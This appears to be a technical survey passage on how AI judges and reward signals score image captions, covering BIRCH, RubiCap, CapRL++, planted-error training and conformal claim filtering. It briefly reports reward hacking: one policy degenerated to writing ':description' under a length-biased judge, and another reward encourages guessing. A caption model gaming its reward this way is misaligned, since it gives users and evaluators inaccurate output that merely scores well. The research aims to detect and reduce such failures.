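A close-up could help with such details. LLaVA 1.5 reduces images to 336 × 336 pixels, so a clock that takes up a twentieth of the photograph's width is only about 17 pixels wide. If a program cuts out a region a fifth as wide from the original photograph and enlarges it to the same size, the clock is about 84 pixels wide, and its hands may become legible. This requires the program to find the clock and the original photograph to be sharp enough. Close-ups are less useful for some claims. To reject "There is a cat under the table", the judge has to search the whole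 area under the table, and to check whether the clock is to the left of the window, it needs an image that includes both.

### Comparing the description with another text

Human annotations, such as the box annotations in HSA-DPO, can give the judge facts it would miss in the image, but only those the annotators recorded.

A reference caption can also show the judge where the policy's caption differs from it, while the judge still decides each point by looking at the image. In the *ClaimDiff-RL* test, Gemini 3 Pro found over a third fewer false claims when it had no human reference, and the omissions it found fell even more, from 0.80 to 0.44 per caption. Without a reference, Gemini had to make its own list of what a good caption should mention, so the list left out any detail it overlooked.

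The benefit is uneven, because a reference draws the judge's attention only to what it mentions. If the human caption doesn't mention the clock, the judge has to check "11:20" without help. *ClaimDiff-RL* also warns that unusual details in a reference can lead the judge to compare captions on unimportant points. Human captions are also expensive, and the paper uses them only for evaluation.

#### BIRCH

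A judge can also write its own comparison text. BIRCH, a method by Zou and colleagues, is meant to counter judges' tendency to prefer the more informative of two answers even when it is wrong. The judge first corrects both answers against the image and merges them into one text, called the anchor. It then compares the original answers with the anchor. In one example, an answer calls an aircraft a Boeing 747, although the image does not show the model. The judge changes this to "a commercial airliner" and notes that it cannot confirm the model.

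When GPT-4o wrote a reference answer from scratch, it often left out correct details and then penalized answers for including them. GPT-4o's accuracy on pairs where the more informative answer was better fell from 85.3% to 80.7%. With BIRCH, which starts from the two answers, it rose to 90.1% because the anchor kept the correct details from both.

The table shows how often four judges agreed with human preferences on the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark.

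| Judge | Usual prompt | BIRCH |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.3% | 75.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% | 73.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 59.0% | 61.5% |

On pairs in which the more informative answer was worse, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, still slightly below chance. The accuracy gap between the two kinds of pairs, which measures the bias, shrank from 59.0 to 44.8 points. Zou and colleagues found that a more informative answer can mislead the judge while it writes the anchor, and that the judge sometimes picks the wrong answer even when the anchor is accurate.

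BIRCH adds no visual information, because the anchor contains only what the judge can see. This probably explains why the weaker LLaVA gained so little. GPT-5 rated the correctness of the original answers at 3.10 and 3.21 on average. It rated anchors written by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 4.38, but those written by the older LLaVA 1.5 13B at only 3.74. A judge that misreads the clock would write the wrong time into the anchor and then treat the wrong answer as confirmed.

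The method also increased the time per comparison from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds in one test. Judges that check one claim at a time would probably gain less from the method.

### Criteria from several models

Different models may notice different details in an image. *RubiCap* (Huang, Salekin and colleagues, Apple and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, March 2026) uses these differences to write a separate list of criteria for each training image.

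Five models describe the image: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Gemma 3 27B and two Qwen models. Gemini 2.5 Pro then receives the image, the five captions and a caption by the policy. It treats a detail as correct if at least three of the five captions contain it, looks for places where the policy's caption falls short of this consensus, and writes a pass/fail criterion for each. A criterion has a weight of 3 for critical failures, such as an invented main object, 2 for important ones and 1 for minor ones. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that a new caption meets:

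$$G = \frac{\sum_m w_m\,\hat{y}_m}{\sum_m w_m},$$

where w_m is the weight of criterion m, and ŷ_m is 1 if the caption meets it and 0 if not.

For the kitchen, the criteria might require the caption to give the time as 10:10 (weight 2), mention exactly one pan (weight 2) and not mention a cat (weight 3). A new caption that corrects the time and drops the cat but keeps the second pan gets 5/7, or about 0.71.

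The judge, a text-only model called Qwen2.5 7B, doesn't see the image and only has to decide whether the caption meets each criterion. Huang and colleagues also trained a policy using a 72-billion-parameter judge that can process images. That policy's captions beat the untrained model's in 68.4% of comparisons, compared with 68.6% for the policy trained with the small text-only judge. They conclude that checking is easy once the criteria state exactly what to look for.

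This is plausible for the errors on the list. But the team writes the criteria only once, before training, and bases them on an early caption by the policy. If the policy later stops mentioning the cat and invents a dog instead, no criterion covers the dog, and the reward stays at 0.71. A judge with access to the image would not help either if it scored only the listed criteria. Writing new criteria during training would fix this, but Huang and colleagues leave that to future work because of the cost, which was about $628 for the single round on 50,000 images.

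However, the trained model does not seem to invent new details excessively. GPT-5.4 compared captions from the trained 7-billion-parameter model, its untrained version, and Qwen models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and gave the trained model the lowest penalty for hallucination. In a separate study, people preferred the trained model's captions to the 72-billion-parameter model's in 61% of comparisons, counting ties as half a win.

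#### When the models share an error

A majority vote removes errors that only one or two of the five models make. Suppose each model misreads a clock 20% of the time, independently of the others. At least three then misread the same clock in only 5.8% of cases, and even then they rarely give the same wrong time. But if all five misread the same 20% of clocks in the same way, the majority is wrong as often as a single model.

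A shared error would make the criterion require the wrong time, so during training the policy would lose reward for reading the clock correctly. Gemini sees the image when it writes the criteria and might notice the mistake, but its instructions define the majority view as the ground truth.

Huang and colleagues did not test how often this happens, but they did vary the number of models. The trained policy beat its untrained version in 58.2% of comparisons with one model, 65.2% with three and 67.6% with five. Going from one model to three gave a clear gain. The further gain from using five is about as large as the variation between results for the final setup, which range from 66.4% to 69.0% across the paper's experiments. Two of the five models come from Google and two from Alibaba, so their errors may overlap.

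Counting may be one of the shared weaknesses. The people who compared the captions noted that human-written ones were more precise about the number of objects. Consensus also excludes details that only one or two models detect, even when those details are correct.

### Testing whether a caption can answer questions

CapRL, a method from 2025, uses no judge to assess the caption during training. Its reward depends on how well a text-only language model can answer multiple-choice questions about the image after reading the caption. If the caption gives the correct time, the language model can answer "What time does the clock show?" Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *CapRL++*, extended the method to video. For a caption c and N sampled questions q_k with correct answers a_k, the main part of the reward is

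$$R_{\text{acc}}(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\mathrm{LLM}(c,\,q_k) = a_k\right].$$

The order of the answer options changes each time, so the language model's preference for a particular position cannot affect the result systematically.

Large vision-language models write the questions in advance. Another model then tries to answer each question with and without the image, and the team keeps only the questions it answers correctly with the image and incorrectly without it. This removes questions such as "What is the stove for?", which can be answered without the photograph. Vision-language models still determine which answers count as correct, but they do so before training instead of during it. If the model that writes a question and the one that filters it both misread the clock as 11:20, that wrong time is recorded as the correct answer.

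The reward mainly measures whether a caption contains useful information. It rarely penalizes false claims unrelated to the questions. If no question concerns animals, the policy can describe a nonexistent cat under the table without lowering its reward. A false claim about the subject of a question may also go unpenalized. If the caption gives the time as 11:20 and this is not among the answer options, the language model has to guess, just as it would if the caption did not mention the time.

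The reward can also encourage guessing. If a caption omits the time, the language model still has about a 25% chance of picking the correct answer from four options. Stating a time therefore raises the expected reward if the policy has more than a 25% chance of being right, and sometimes even if its chance is lower, since a wrong time may not be among the options.

Results on HAT, a benchmark for image captions, fit this analysis. Both measures run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

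| Model | Factuality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 79.3 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B after CapRL++ | 80.5 | 73.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 83.8 | 69.7 |

The small model's coverage rose by 14.4 points and overtook that of a model 24 times its size, but its factuality rose by only 1.2 points. The policy apparently added detail without increasing the share of errors, but a longer caption with the same share of errors still contains more false claims in total.

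The method avoids some problems with judges that grade whole captions. Yang and colleagues trained the same small model with two such judges. One gave short captions higher scores, and the policy trained with it eventually wrote only ":description". The other favored long captions, and its policy produced long passages only loosely related to the image. CapRL has a milder flaw. Huang and colleagues found that a released CapRL model often ended its captions by stating that the description should give a text-only model enough information to answer any question about the image.

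*RubiCap* fairly criticizes multiple-choice questions for failing to penalize errors outside the options, but it has a similar gap for errors outside its criteria. Both methods check a fixed list of facts, while RLAIF-V checks whatever the policy has written. Combining the two approaches could help, with prepared questions encouraging the policy to mention important details and a visual judge checking the claims it adds.

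### Learning from planted errors

Another option is to train the judge itself to interpret images more accurately. This requires correct labels, which are hard to get without relying on another judge that might be just as inaccurate. One solution, used to train the TLDR reward model, is to plant errors in correct captions. The position of each error is then certain and doesn't depend on any model's interpretation of the image.

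The planted errors have to be plausible, because a model that can find them from the text alone learns nothing about looking at the image. A filter like the one in CapRL++ could discard any planted error that a model can find without the image. But experiments by Cai and colleagues suggest that even plausible planted errors may be easier to catch than a policy's own mistakes. Mistakes already in the original captions would also be wrongly labeled as correct.

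### Leaving out uncertain claims

Another approach accepts that the judge will sometimes be unsure and removes the claims it doubts. IntroConformal, by Atabuzzaman and colleagues, does this with a statistical guarantee. It splits a finished description into claims and asks the model that wrote it whether each one is true. The score of a claim c is

$$S(c) = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}.$$

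The method keeps claims with a score of at least λ and deletes the rest. It chooses the threshold λ on a calibration set of n descriptions whose claims already have labels. For each possible threshold, it calculates the share of false claims among those kept in each description and averages these shares. A description with no claims left counts as having no errors. The method then selects the lowest threshold for which

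$$\hat{R}(\lambda) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} \le \alpha,$$

where R̂(λ) is the average share of false claims, α is the highest acceptable share and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. The square root is a safety margin, because the calibration set might happen to be easier than other images.

With 400 descriptions and α and δ both set to 0.1, the margin is 0.054, so the share of false claims in the calibration set may be at most 4.6%. But the method may try up to 20,000 thresholds, and some could pass by luck. After correcting for this, Atabuzzaman and colleagues can guarantee, with a probability of at least 90%, that the expected share of false claims in what remains is at most 17%, not 10%. This is an average over descriptions, so any one of them can still contain many errors.

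The guarantee holds even if the model perceives images poorly. If the model gives true and false claims the same scores, no threshold can separate them, and the method has to delete nearly everything to stay within the limit. Poor perception then leads to missing information instead of false claims. The method's usefulness therefore depends on how well the scores separate true claims from false ones. Atabuzzaman and colleagues report that their yes/no score leaves fewer descriptions empty than an earlier method that checks claims with CLIP.

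The guarantee requires correct labels. GPT-5.4 produced the labels for two of the study's three tasks. A human annotator reviewed 372 of them and agreed with 86%. If GPT-5.4 misses certain errors, the calibration counts them as true claims. If such errors made up 5% of the remaining claims, the actual limit could be 22% instead of 17%.

The guarantee also holds only if the calibration descriptions come from the same distribution as those the method will later filter. A threshold calibrated on ordinary photographs guarantees nothing for charts or unusual scenes. This condition is especially hard to meet during training, because every update changes the policy and therefore the claims it makes. A threshold calibrated on the policy's early descriptions would have to be recalibrated with new labels before the guarantee applied to later ones.
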